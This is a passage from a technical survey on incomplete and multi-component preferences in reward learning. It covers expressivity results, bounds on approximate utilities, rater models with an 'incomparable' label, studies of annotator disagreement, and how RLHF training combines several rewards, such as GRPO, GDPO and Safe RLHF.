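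The developers could also require that $aa$ keep the highest total reward, but any additive reward that makes $aa$ the only best trajectory also makes $bb$ the only worst one. This doesn't matter as long as the robot can take corridor $a$ twice. If corridor $a$ closes before the second trip and the robot knows this in advance, it will choose $ab$, though the manager prefers $bb$.

### How much the optimal policies can lose

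Drago and colleagues bound the loss from planning with an approximate utility $\hat u$ instead of $u$. For two policies, let

$$\Delta(\pi,\pi';u)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max\big\{0,\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[u_j]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[u_j]\big\}$$

be the total amount by which $\pi'$ falls short of $\pi$. Gains in one component don't make up for losses in another. Write $\Pi^*(u)$ for the set of Pareto-optimal policies under $u$. The distance between the two Pareto-optimal sets is

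$$L(u,\hat u)=\max\Big\{\sup_{\pi\in\Pi^*(u)}\inf_{\hat\pi\in\Pi^*(\hat u)}\Delta(\pi,\hat\pi;u),\ \sup_{\hat\pi\in\Pi^*(\hat u)}\inf_{\pi\in\Pi^*(u)}\Delta(\hat\pi,\pi;\hat u)\Big\}.$$

So for each policy in one set, we find the policy in the other set that falls short of it least, and then take the worst case. Theorem 6.1 states that if the squared errors of all trajectories and components add up to at most $\eta$, then

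$$L(u,\hat u)\le 2\sqrt{m\eta}.$$

To prove this, take any $\pi$ in $\Pi^*(u)$. Among the policies that do at least as well as $\pi$ in every component of $\hat u$, let $\hat\pi$ be one with the highest sum of components. It is Pareto-optimal under $\hat u$, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. For each component,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[u_j]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[u_j]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[u_j-\hat u_j]+\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat u_j]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat u_j]\big)+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat u_j-u_j].$$

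The choice of $\hat\pi$ ensures that the middle term is never positive. Each of the other terms is at most $e_j$, the largest error of any trajectory in component $j$. So $\Delta(\pi,\hat\pi;u) \le 2\sum_j e_j \le 2\sqrt m\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2} \le 2\sqrt{m\eta}$, where the second inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz. Exchanging $u$ and $\hat u$ gives the other half. The published proof leaves the choice of $\hat\pi$ implicit and cites only its Pareto-optimality, which isn't enough on its own.

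For the robot, the bound is $2\sqrt{0.3025}=1.1$. This is uninformative, since all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and no policy can lose more than 1. The actual loss is always below 0.55, but comes close to it when $u(ab)$ is just above 0.45. Every trajectory has an error of 0.275, so the intermediate bound $2e_1$ is 0.55, which is much better. The theorem replaces the largest error with the square root of the sum of the squared errors, which can be up to $\sqrt N$ times as large for $N$ trajectories.

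With one component, the theorem is informative only if $\eta$ is below 0.25. For 102 million trajectories, this requires a typical error below about 0.00005. The theorem is therefore useful mainly when there are few trajectories or the utility is almost exactly additive. In other cases, developers could minimise the largest error by solving a linear programme and use the bound $2e_1$. If the largest error is less than half the minimum gap, the rewards preserve the whole ranking.

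Even a small bound needs careful interpretation, because it measures losses in utilities that the programme assigned. Taking $ab$ instead of $aa$ reduces utility by 0.3 if $u(ab)=0.7$ and by 0.5 if $u(ab)=0.5$, and the manager's ranking gives no basis for either figure.

A more serious problem with several components is that the theorem guarantees only that the approximate set contains good policies, not that every policy in it is good. Suppose the only two trajectories are $x$ and $y$, with utilities $(1, 0.51)$ and $(0, 0.50)$, and the approximation swaps the second entries. Now $y$ is Pareto-optimal under the approximation, and a developer who picks it loses all of the first component. But $L$ is only 0.01, because $x$ is Pareto-optimal under both utilities and falls only 0.01 short of $y$ under the approximate one. This can't happen with one component, since every policy that is optimal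 under $\hat u$ loses at most $2e_1$.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* claims that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Bowling and colleagues identify the assumptions it needs. They start from preferences over lotteries of histories, assume the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and add a fifth, *temporal $\gamma$-indifference*. It requires that putting a step $t$ before two histories multiply the difference in value between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. If $\gamma(t)=1$, this means that an even chance of "$t$, then $h_1$" or $h_2$ is exactly as good as an even chance of "$t$, then $h_2$" or $h_1$. All five axioms hold exactly when there is a utility with

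$$u(t\,h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

The manager's ranking violates the fifth axiom, which says that the first step can't reverse a preference about what follows. After a first trip through $a$ she prefers $a$ for the second, and after $b$ she prefers $b$. Bowling and colleagues say that a well-known counterexample from David Abel and co-authors violates the same axiom. In that example, an agent should take different actions in two states, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which state.

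The discount $\gamma(t)$ makes this form more flexible than a plain sum. Let $a$ have reward −0.6 and discount 1, and let $b$ have reward −1 and discount 0.5. The utilities of $aa$, $ba$, $bb$ and $ab$ are then −1.2, −1.3, −1.5 and −1.6. No plain sum can produce this ranking, because $aa$ can be better than $ba$ only if $a$ has a higher first-step reward than $b$, and $bb$ can be better than $ab$ only if the reverse is true. However, Drago and colleagues let rewards depend on the stage, while Bowling and colleagues allow this only if the agent's observations include the time.

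The utilities for an incomplete preference can still split into steps. Suppose a set of utilities represents a preference over lotteries of histories up to some maximum length, as in the theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok. Two lotteries are equally good only if every utility in the set gives them equal expected values. So if the preference satisfies temporal $\gamma$-indifference, each utility must satisfy the equation above, with its own rewards and a shared discount. Completeness alone doesn't guarantee such a split, since the manager's preferences are complete but don't split into steps.

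So the hypothesis is true of some goals and false of others, and Bowling and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Their axioms may be stronger than a developer needs, since they cover all lotteries over histories. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that reinforcement learning usually considers only the distributions that some policy can produce.

A developer can often restore additivity by enlarging the state. If the robot's state on the second trip includes the corridor it used on the first, there are six rewards instead of four, and they can represent any ranking of the four trajectories. This works well when the preference depends on one or two facts about the past. If it depends on the whole history, the enlarged state must contain all of it, and planning is as hard as before.

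### Several rewards with lower bounds

Several rewards can express more than a single reward can if we use them differently. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) considers a designer who divides policies into good and bad. A policy is acceptable if its expected total for each reward reaches that reward's lower bound. Suppose the manager wants to accept $aa$ and $bb$ and reject $ab$ and $ba$. One reward can give 1 point for corridor $a$ on the first trip and −1 on the second, and the other can be its negative. The totals are $(0,0)$ for $aa$ and $bb$, $(1,-1)$ for $ab$ and $(-1,1)$ for $ba$. If both lower bounds are 0, only $aa$ and $bb$ are acceptable.

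Miura proves that suitable rewards exist exactly when no bad policy takes each step as often, on average, as some mixture of good policies. One reward is enough exactly when no mixture of bad policies has the same average step counts as a mixture of good ones. For deterministic policies, several rewards are enough if no good policy takes every step exactly as often as a bad one. But a robot that tosses a coin before each trip takes each step as often, on average, as an even mixture of $aa$ and $bb$, although it changes corridors half of the time. Its expected totals are therefore also $(0,0)$, and no number of rewards can exclude it.

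Lower bounds of this kind violate independence. Both $ab$ and $ba$ are unacceptable on their own, but an even chance of the two is acceptable. Bowling and colleagues show similar violations for tasks that maximise one reward subject to a bound on another. Accepting such a mixture seems reasonable for a fuel budget, where only the average matters, but not for the hospital, where each change of corridor is a nuisance.

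Miura leaves open what happens if the acceptable policies are the Pareto-optimal ones instead. In the robot example, Pareto-optimality can't separate the good trajectories from the bad ones, however many rewards we use. If $aa$ and $bb$ are both Pareto-optimal, each is best for some weighted sum of the rewards with positive weights. As we shift gradually from the weights for $aa$ to those for $bb$, the advantage of corridor $a$ over $b$ eventually falls to zero on each trip. When it first reaches zero on one trip, $a$ is still at least as good as $b$ on the other, so using $b$ on the one trip and $a$ on the other is also best. That trajectory is therefore Pareto-optimal too, although it changes corridors.

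### Other ways to specify a goal

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying a goal by the rankings of policies that each can express. Utilities over whole trajectories can express everything that Markovian rewards can, and more. They are exactly as expressive as an arbitrary function of a trajectory's total reward. For example, we can give the robot 1 point for using $b$ on the first trip and 2 points for using it on the second. The totals for $aa$, $ba$, $ab$ and $bb$ are then 0, 1, 2 and 3. Since these are all different, a function of the total can give each trajectory any utility we like. But the agent must then keep track of its total so far, and backward planning on the original state no longer works.

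*Reward machines* are a compromise that adds a finite memory, which is updated at each step and can affect the reward. For the robot, the memory only has to record the first corridor. Subramani and colleagues find that reward machines can express some goals that several of the other formalisms can't, and that each of those can express some that reward machines can't. They suspect that the most expressive formalisms are generally intractable, but they don't analyse how hard each one is to optimise. They also consider only policies that depend on the current state, and require every goal to rank all policies, so no two policies can be incomparable.

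Rodriguez-Soto notes in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* that there is still no general account of which functions for combining several rewards into one number guarantee that an optimal policy exists. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) defines the goal directly by preferences instead of rewards, arguing that the usual assumption of an underlying reward function is unrealistic and hard to verify.

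## Learning several components from human comparisons

So far we have mostly taken the preference order as given. In practice, developers have only a sample of noisy labels, and what they can recover about the order depends on which labels they ask for.

### What forced choices do to a single score

Take again the rater who prefers $A^+$ to $A$ and $B^+$ to $B$, but can't rank either accurate answer against either kind one. Suppose she has to choose in every pair. She picks the improved version over the plain one 95% of the time, flips a fair coin otherwise, and sees all six pairs equally often. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores make each answer's expected number of wins equal its observed number, which gives these predictions:

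| Pair | How often she picks the first | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| $A^+$ and $A$ | 95% | 72.5% |
| $A^+$ and $B$ | 50% | 72.5% |
| $A^+$ and $B^+$ | 50% | 50% |

The model makes the same prediction for a pair where she has a firm preference as for a pair where she has none. If there are $m$ mutually incomparable kinds of answer instead of two, each with a plain and an improved version, the prediction in the first two rows becomes $0.5+0.45/m$. For ten kinds it is 54.5%, so the score barely reflects her firm preferences.

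Developers can discard the pairs that she can't rank. Bianconi notes that Christiano and colleagues did this. The fitted gap between $A^+$ and $A$ is then 2.94 points, which correctly predicts 95%. But no remaining pair compares an accurate answer with a kind one, so we can add any constant to the scores of both kind answers without changing the fit. A neural network will still score all four answers. Whether it scores $B$ above $A^+$ depends on how it generalises from other pairs, and the policy will be optimised for that accidental ranking.

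### What different labels can identify

Even with unlimited data, each kind of label leaves something open:

| Labels | What they determine | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| One overall choice | one score per answer, up to a constant for each prompt | the components behind the score |
| One choice per named aspect | one score per aspect, up to a constant for each prompt | how the aspects combine, and any aspect nobody asked about |
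| Better, worse, equal or incomparable | the order of the compared answers | the sizes of differences, and part of the ranking within each component |

Suppose a rater's overall choices follow a weighted sum $w\cdot u(x)$ of several components. For any invertible matrix $M$, the components $Mu(x)$ with weights $(M^{-1})^\top w$ give the same sum and therefore the same choices. So does a single component equal to the sum. Overall choices alone don't determine the components, or even how many there are.

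Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, appear to avoid this problem. They assume that a hidden list of weights governs each choice, with

$$P(x \text{ chosen over } y)=\sigma\big(\eta\, w\cdot(R(x)-R(y))\big),$$

where $R$ lists a trajectory's total rewards and $\eta$ sets how consistent the rater is. They also assume that the differences $R(x)-R(y)$ are bounded and span all $d$ dimensions. About $d\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons are then enough to estimate the weights to within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, and they argue that no method can manage with fewer than about $d/\varepsilon^2$. But the proofs use the values of $R$ as inputs to a logistic regression. The method therefore recovers the weights of components that the developer already has. A rater with fixed weights can also rank or tie every pair, so incomparability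 never arises.

Cherukuri and Lala want to recover a whole range of admissible weights and compute the Pareto-optimal policies from it. They guarantee that every estimated list of weights is close to an admissible one, but some admissible lists may be far from every estimated one. An estimate containing a single admissible list would satisfy this guarantee, but would usually yield only one of the Pareto-optimal policies.

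Labels for named aspects avoid the mixing problem, because each aspect has its own comparisons. But the fitted sizes reflect how reliably the rater notices a difference, which needn't match how much she cares about it. If she easily sees small differences in accuracy but is often unsure about kindness, accuracy will get the larger numbers. The labels also don't show whether her preference is the component-wise order of these aspects. She may trade accuracy against kindness at a definite rate, like the shopper who was indifferent between two bundles of fruit. To find out, developers need overall labels for pairs in which the aspects conflict. Bianconi adds that raters who don't know the dimensions of the reward model may each judge by different criteria.

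The four labels "better", "worse", "equal" and "incomparable" record the order directly. If they are free of noise and cover every pair, we can construct a compatible utility from them, but many other utilities fit the same labels. *Preference Identification* (2018) similarly reports that, under suitable conditions, an experimenter can learn a preference to any desired precision from finitely many binary choices, but that utility functions are harder to identify. If the labels are noisy, we can infer something about the sizes of differences from their frequencies, but only with an assumption about how the rater produces her labels.

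### Conditions on a rater with four labels

Bianconi's thesis makes such an assumption. It supposes that a rater who compares trajectories $x$ and $y$ considers the differences $\delta_i=u_i(x)-u_i(y)$ in her $d$ components and then draws one of the four labels at random, with probabilities that depend only on these differences. The thesis sets six conditions on the probabilities:

1. If $x$ becomes better without limit on every component, the probability of "better" tends to 1.
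2. If $x$ becomes worse without limit on every component, the probability of "worse" tends to 1.
3. If all differences shrink to zero, the probability of "equal" tends to 1.
4. If all differences grow without limit but have mixed signs, the probability of "incomparable" tends to 1.
5. If all differences are the same number, the probability of "incomparable" is 0.
6. On a straight line from one of these extreme cases to another, the probabilities of the two labels concerned change monotonically.

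The fifth condition makes the model agree with the ordinary case of a single score, in which nothing is incomparable.

### Why the loss can't be convex

Developers fit the components by minimising the *negative log-likelihood*, the sum of $-\log P(\text{label})$ over all labels. For the Bradley-Terry model, this loss is convex in the scores, so any local minimum is also global. Bianconi proves that no model satisfying the conditions has this property.

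Let $\delta=(t,-t)$, so that the components conflict whenever $t\neq 0$. By the fourth condition, the probability of "incomparable" is close to 1 when $|t|$ is large, so the loss for this label is close to 0. At $t=0$ the probability is 0 and the loss is infinite. A convex function's value at the midpoint of an interval can't exceed the average of its values at the endpoints, so the loss isn't convex.

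This proof uses the infinite loss at zero, which is an artefact of requiring a probability of exactly 0. In their later paper with Bianconi, Drago and colleagues prove the result under weaker conditions, which only require each label to be the most probable in its limiting case. We can prove this version using the fact that a convex function bounded above on a whole line is constant. Suppose the loss were convex for all four labels, and consider the same line.

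- "Incomparable" is the most probable label at both ends, so its loss is bounded and its probability must be some constant $c$ along the whole line.
- "Equal" has a probability above $c$ at zero and below $c$ at both ends. Its loss therefore rises in both directions. A convex function that has started to rise keeps rising at least as steeply, so the probability of "equal" tends to 0.
- At the ends, "better" and "worse" then share the remaining $1-c$. Each has less than $c$, so each has more than $1-2c$. This is positive, because at zero "equal" and "incomparable" together have more than $2c$. The losses for "better" and "worse" are therefore also bounded, and their probabilities constant.
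- Their probabilities then add up to $1-c$ everywhere, which leaves 0 for "equal", even at $t=0$. This is a contradiction.

A convex loss is also undesirable here because, if the model treats all components alike, there is always a best fit that needs only a single score. Swapping the components of a best fit doesn't change how well it fits. If the loss is convex in the utilities, averaging a best fit with all its swapped versions gives a fit that is at least as good, and in this average all the components are equal.

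Losing convexity probably matters little in practice for language models, because their reward models are neural networks, whose loss isn't convex in the parameters anyway. For simple linear models, the optimiser is no longer guaranteed to find the best fit.

### Models A, B and C

All three of Bianconi's models give each label a score $f$ and make its probability proportional to $e^f$. In Model A the scores are

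$$f_{\text{better}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_i\delta_i,\qquad f_{\text{worse}}=-f_{\text{better}},\qquad f_{\text{equal}}=K,\qquad f_{\text{incomparable}}=\sqrt{\sum_i(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^2}-\alpha,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average difference. The last score measures how much the components disagree. Raising $\alpha$ makes the rater more willing to overlook a small disadvantage on one component when the advantages elsewhere are large. With two components, $K=1$ and $\alpha=0$, the probabilities are:

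| Differences | Better | Worse | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,2)$ | 82% | 0% | 13% | 5% |
| $(2,0)$ | 37% | 2% | 24% | 37% |
| $(2,-2)$ | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |
| $(0,0)$ | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |

The second row differs from a compatible utility, under which $x$ would be strictly better.

Model B replaces the single score for incomparability with $2^d-2$ scores, one for each way of giving the components mixed signs. With three components, one of these scores is $\delta_1+\delta_2-\delta_3$. The probability of "incomparable" is the sum of the probabilities for these mixed-sign scores. The scores for "better" and "worse" are $\alpha+\sum_i\delta_i$ and $\alpha-\sum_i\delta_i$, and the score for "equal" is again the constant $K$. The number of scores roughly doubles with each extra component, whereas the computation for Model A grows only in proportion to $d$.

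Model C drops some of the conditions so that its loss is convex. It has no label "equal". The score for "better" is $\sum_i\delta_i$, the score for "worse" is the negative of that sum, and the score for "incomparable" is a constant. This is an older extension of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties, applied to the sum of the components, with "incomparable" in place of "tie". The probability of "incomparable" is therefore highest when the sums are close, whether or not the components conflict.

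Models A and B only approximately meet the conditions, although Bianconi describes them as meeting the conditions apart from a small correction for the fifth. In the table, the probability of "equal" at $(0,0)$ is 48%, not 100%. With three components and the same constants, Model B gives two identical trajectories a 56% probability of being incomparable. Model A also violates the fourth condition if there are seven or more components. When $x$ is far better on six of seven components and worse by the same amount on the seventh, the score for "better" grows slightly faster than the score for "incomparable".

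Drago and colleagues fix this in a revised version of Model A, which they call the multi-objective Bradley-Terry model. It multiplies the measure of disagreement by a factor $\gamma$, the rater's sensitivity to conflict, and halves the sum $\sum_i\delta_i$ instead of dividing it by $\sqrt d$. The weaker conditions hold if the constant for "equal" is positive, the constant added for "incomparable" is zero or negative, and $\gamma$ is above a threshold that rises with the number of components. The threshold is 0 for two components and about 0.31 for three.

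### Tests with simulated raters

In the thesis, Bianconi tested the models only on synthetic labels generated from one of the same three models. Bianconi knew of no public dataset of preferences that included incomparable pairs.

In the first experiment, each trajectory had three features with random values between 0 and 1, and each of two components was a weighted sum of the features. The simulated rater labelled 5,000 pairs. Bianconi fitted the weights to 4,000 of them and kept 1,000 for testing, with $K$ and $\alpha$ set to their true values. The table shows the weights when the rater and the fitted model were of the same type. (The thesis prints the last true weight as 5, but all three fits indicate −5.)

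| | Weights in first component | Weights in second component |
|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 2, 3) | (4, −1, −5) |
| Model A | (1.35, 2.21, 3.34) | (5.33, −1.00, −6.16) |
| Model B | (3.31, 4.26, 5.88) | (10.80, −1.51, −11.50) |
| Model C | (1.65, 0.26, −1.08) | (2.14, 0.47, −0.39) |

Bianconi considers the fits of Models A and B very close to the truth apart from a scale factor. But when the constants are fixed, the scale isn't arbitrary, because larger differences make the labels more predictable. Model B's fitted rater is therefore much more decisive than the real one.

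Model C failed to recover either component, but it learned roughly the right total. Its fitted weights add up to 3.79, 0.74 and −1.48, about three quarters of the true sums of 5, 1 and −2. The loss depends only on the sum of the two components, so any way of dividing that sum fits equally well. Bianconi reports that the components always tend to become equal because the loss has the same gradient for both, but equal gradients preserve the difference between their starting values, and the printed components are still different.

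The thesis also compared the fitted and true label probabilities for all nine combinations of rater and learner, using the average Jensen-Shannon divergence. The divergence is 0 if two distributions are identical and at most about 0.69.

| Simulated rater | Model A fitted | Model B fitted | Model C fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.0048 | 0.0082 | 0.0792 |
| Model B | 0.0072 | 0.0043 | 0.1347 |
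| Model C | 0.0332 | 0.0303 | 0.0032 |

Models A and B can nearly replace each other here, while Model C predicts their labels poorly.

The second experiment used a grid of 5 by 5 cells with two obstacles. The three true rewards were a point for being in the goal cell with a small penalty elsewhere, a penalty that grew towards the bottom row, and a penalty for being next to an obstacle. A random policy produced 300 trajectories, and the simulated rater labelled all 44,850 pairs of them. Bianconi fitted each model ten times from different starting points:

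| | Mean loss | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5,202.66 | 1.08 | 5,201.78 | 5,204.74 | 0.932 |
| Model B | 13,277.83 | 23.96 | 13,264.60 | 13,345.03 | 0.904 |

The F1 score measures how well the model predicts the labels, with 1 for perfect prediction. The two models' losses aren't comparable, since they come from different raters. The ten runs of each model agree closely, so bad local minima were not a serious problem. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model, fitted without the incomparable pairs, learned roughly the average of the three rewards.

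Both models need many labels. Model B had only 77 parameters, but its F1 score was 0.31 with 500 pairs, 0.28 with 1,000, 0.61 with 2,000 and 0.68 with 5,000. Bianconi also replaced some labels with random ones. Model B scored 0.74 when one label in a thousand was wrong and 0.78 when one in a hundred was wrong. Such rare errors can't explain the drop from 0.90, so other differences between the experiments probably affected the scores too.

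### Which components these models can recover

The ten runs reached similar losses but may have found different components. Model A's probabilities depend only on the sum of the differences and their spread around the average. Neither changes if we replace each component with twice the average of all components minus that component. With two components this swaps them, but with three it can change the order. For example, the differences $(3,0,0)$, for which $x$ is strictly better, become $(-1,2,2)$, for which the trajectories are incomparable. Model A assigns the same label probabilities in both cases.

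More generally, with three or more components we can rotate the utilities by any angle around the line on which all components are equal, and no amount of data can distinguish the rotated versions. Bianconi observed that Model A's three rewards were less clearly separated on the grid than Model B's. The rotations explain this more simply than Bianconi's suggestion that Model A's loss might have more local irregularities.

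Unlike Model A, Model B can identify three components, although Bianconi calls the two models equally expressive. If the constants are known, Model B's probabilities determine $\sum_i\delta_i$ and $\prod_i\cosh\delta_i$. For small differences, the product gives the sum of their squares, and for larger ones it also gives the sum of their fourth powers. If the utilities vary enough, only reordering the components preserves all three sums.

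The revised model adds another ambiguity if developers estimate $\gamma$ together with the utilities. We can triple each component's distance from the average and divide $\gamma$ by three without changing any probability. The differences $(3,1)$ then become $(5,-1)$, so a strict preference turns into incomparability even with two components. We can't tell from the labels whether the rater sees a small conflict and is sensitive to it or sees a large one and is less sensitive. Developers would have to fix $\gamma$ by assumption, and that assumption would partly determine which policies are Pareto-optimal. Drago and colleagues highlight that such invariances affect Pareto-optimality.

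These ambiguities come from the rater models rather than the four labels. If a rater consistently labels $x$ as better than $y$, that preference is known regardless of the fitted utilities. Developers can therefore check the fitted components against consistently labeled pairs.

### Incomparability, disagreement and noise

Suppose half of all raters choose one answer and half choose the other. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, give three explanations that forced, anonymous choices can't distinguish. Two further measurements would separate them:

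| Explanation | Raters who pick the first answer | A rater's two labels differ | Raters who say "neither" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's judgment is random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two camps with firm, opposite preferences | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Even a clear majority does not show how many raters had a preference. If 70% of responses choose the first answer, up to 60% of all responses may come from raters who have no preference and choose at random. Half of these, or 30% of all responses, would choose the first answer by chance, and the remaining 40% of responses would all come from raters who prefer it.

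To measure lasting disagreement, Saravanan and colleagues compare how often two labels from different raters differ with how often two labels from the same rater differ. The gap between the two rates is half the variance of the raters' stable leanings, where each leaning is on a scale from −1 to 1. They measure missing preferences directly by letting raters answer "neither". They prove that developers need both measurements to separate all three explanations, and confirm this on simulated data.

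The result assumes that raters without a preference flip a fair coin each time. If they remember their first answer, or always take the longer option when undecided, their repeated labels will agree and look like a firm preference. The method also needs a lot of data if applied to single pairs. To classify one pair with 95% confidence when the true values are at least 0.1 from the thresholds, it is enough to have about 61,000 single labels, 15,000 repeated pairs of labels and 1,000 labels with the option to abstain. Far fewer labels worked in the simulations, but real datasets often have only a few per pair, so developers would have to pool similar pairs.

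The label "neither" still covers ties, refusals and incomparability. The small-improvement test can separate ties from the rest, and improving each answer in turn can rule out an imprecise judgment on a single criterion. Even then, a rater may be unable to decide because the prompt is ambiguous or because she lacks information. Drago and colleagues recognise this but consider only incomparability that comes from conflicting objectives. If their model were fitted to labels that reflect both kinds of indecision, it could represent a confusing prompt as a conflict between components.

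### Evidence from real raters

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied each annotator's labels in two datasets of language model answers. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs and could declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers, unless no annotator had more than a slight preference.

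| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with significant preferences both ways | 11% | 15% |
| Agreement between annotators (weighted kappa) | 0.268 | 0.389 |

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 when they agree perfectly. So disagreement is common, but these figures don't measure incomparability, because neither dataset had a label for it and scoring each answer separately can only rank two answers or tie them.

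Zhang and colleagues also read samples of the diverging pairs and identified likely causes. A pair could have more than one. Differences in length played a part in 38% of the sampled pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. The figures for the two datasets were 20% and 32% respectively for differences in format, 20% and 22% for underspecified prompts, and 14% and 24% for errors in the answers. They conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes rather than mistakes.

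That seems plausible, but the evidence doesn't quite establish it. If one answer is long and thorough and the other is short and clear, some raters may firmly prefer the long one and others the short one. Alternatively, each rater may be unable to rank them and might choose differently on another day. Both cases would produce the same labels, and the disagreement would appear to have the same cause. Having the same raters label the same pairs again would help distinguish the two cases.

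The study also shows how reward models treat such pairs. On HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict aggregated scores gave its preferred answer an average lead of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a preference. The lead was still 1.22 points on diverging pairs and 1.34 on pairs with significant preferences both ways. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators called a tie, a Bradley-Terry model with 27 billion parameters gave its preferred answer a 76% chance of winning on average, against 84% when they agreed on a preference. (This figure can't fall below 50%, because the preferred answer is by definition the one with the higher score.)

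Training the Bradley-Terry model for MultiPref on every annotator's label instead of the majority's made it less decisive on ties (58% instead of 66%), but also on agreed preferences (67% instead of 79%). Zhang and colleagues had more success with models that predict a distribution of rewards for each answer. Their AUROC for telling diverging pairs from agreed ones was 0.16 higher than that of standard models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Developers can use the spread of such a distribution to flag divisive pairs, but it doesn't show which components conflict.

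### Cycles and the number of components

Circular choices are also hard to interpret. If a rater can't rank any two of three answers and flips a fair coin for each pair, her choices form a cycle a quarter of the time. Majority preferences can be circular even when no single rater's are. If three raters rank the answers $x,y,z$, then $y,z,x$, then $z,x,y$, two of the three prefer $x$ to $y$, two prefer $y$ to $z$, and two prefer $z$ to $x$. A cycle is good evidence that a rater's own preference is circular only if she repeats it consistently.

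No compatible utility can represent a stable cycle, but a model can predict one if it scores pairs instead of single answers. Suppose each answer $x$ has two numbers, $a(x)$ and $b(x)$, and the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$\sigma\big(a(x)b(y)-b(x)a(y)\big).$$

If the model represents three answers as $(1,0)$, $(-0.5,0.87)$ and $(-0.5,-0.87)$, it predicts that each beats the next about 70% of the time and that the last beats the first equally often. The best Bradley-Terry fit predicts 50% for all three pairs. The vector model gives each answer a list of numbers, as a utility with several components does, but it doesn't compare the lists component by component, so better predictions from it wouldn't be evidence for a compatible utility.

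Several scores can also describe differences between people. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) extracts many reward components from ordinary binary comparisons. It represents answers by a language model's internal features and uses principal component analysis to find perpendicular directions in those features, each of which becomes a reward. A small set of a user's choices then determines that user's weights on the rewards. The components depend on the choice of features and on the requirement that they be perpendicular, so another method could find different components that fit equally well. Each user's weighted sum also ranks every pair of answers, so the method can't represent a user who finds two answers incomparable.

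If developers know which rater gave each label, they can test how many components such a model needs to predict choices well. If rater $r$ scores answer $x$ by $w_r\cdot u(x)$, where $u(x)$ has $d$ components, the table of all raters' scores has rank at most $d$, and adding components beyond that rank doesn't improve predictions. But if all raters use the same weights for accuracy and kindness, the rank is 1, even though each rater considers both. The number of components the model needs therefore measures how much raters differ from each other, and it can be lower or higher than the number one rater needs.

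## What the representation justifies in training practice

Developers who train language models with several rewards usually start from the components, not from a preference order. They choose a few qualities, such as helpfulness and safety, build a score for each, and decide how to combine the scores. Every finite preorder has a compatible utility with several components, but this justifies only part of this practice.

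### How developers combine several rewards

The simplest method is *scalarisation*, which turns the components into one number, usually a weighted sum. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the example of Kimi k1.5, a 2025 model whose developers combined automatic checks, learned reward models and a length reward with its own weight.

Many developers optimise the sum with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). For each prompt, the training program samples a group of responses and computes each one's weighted sum of rewards, which *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes as the standard approach. It then subtracts the group's average from each sum and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, sets how strongly training raises or lowers that response's probability.

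Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that this procedure loses information. Suppose two responses are each scored on two rewards, and each reward is 0 or 1. Totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages, −0.71 and 0.71, as totals of 0 and 2. Their method, also called GDPO, normalises each reward separately before adding them, so a response that is better on both rewards gets an advantage of 1.41 instead of 0.71.

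The test used a model with 7 billion parameters that solves mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. A variant gave the length reward only when the answer was correct. The table shows the results on AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
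| GRPO, length always rewarded | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length always rewarded | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Other developers set a limit on one quality instead of giving it a weight. In Safe RLHF, which *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes, Dai and colleagues fit a reward model $r$ to comparisons of helpfulness and a cost model $c$ to comparisons of harm. The policy then maximises the expected reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit $d$. In practice, training maximises

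$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c]-d\big)$$

and raises $\lambda$ while the cost is too high, as *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains for a similar set-up. So the weight on harm is still there, but the limit determines it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) varied $\lambda$ while selecting the best of several sampled responses. Values below a critical level broke the limit, and values above it gave up helpfulness unnecessarily.

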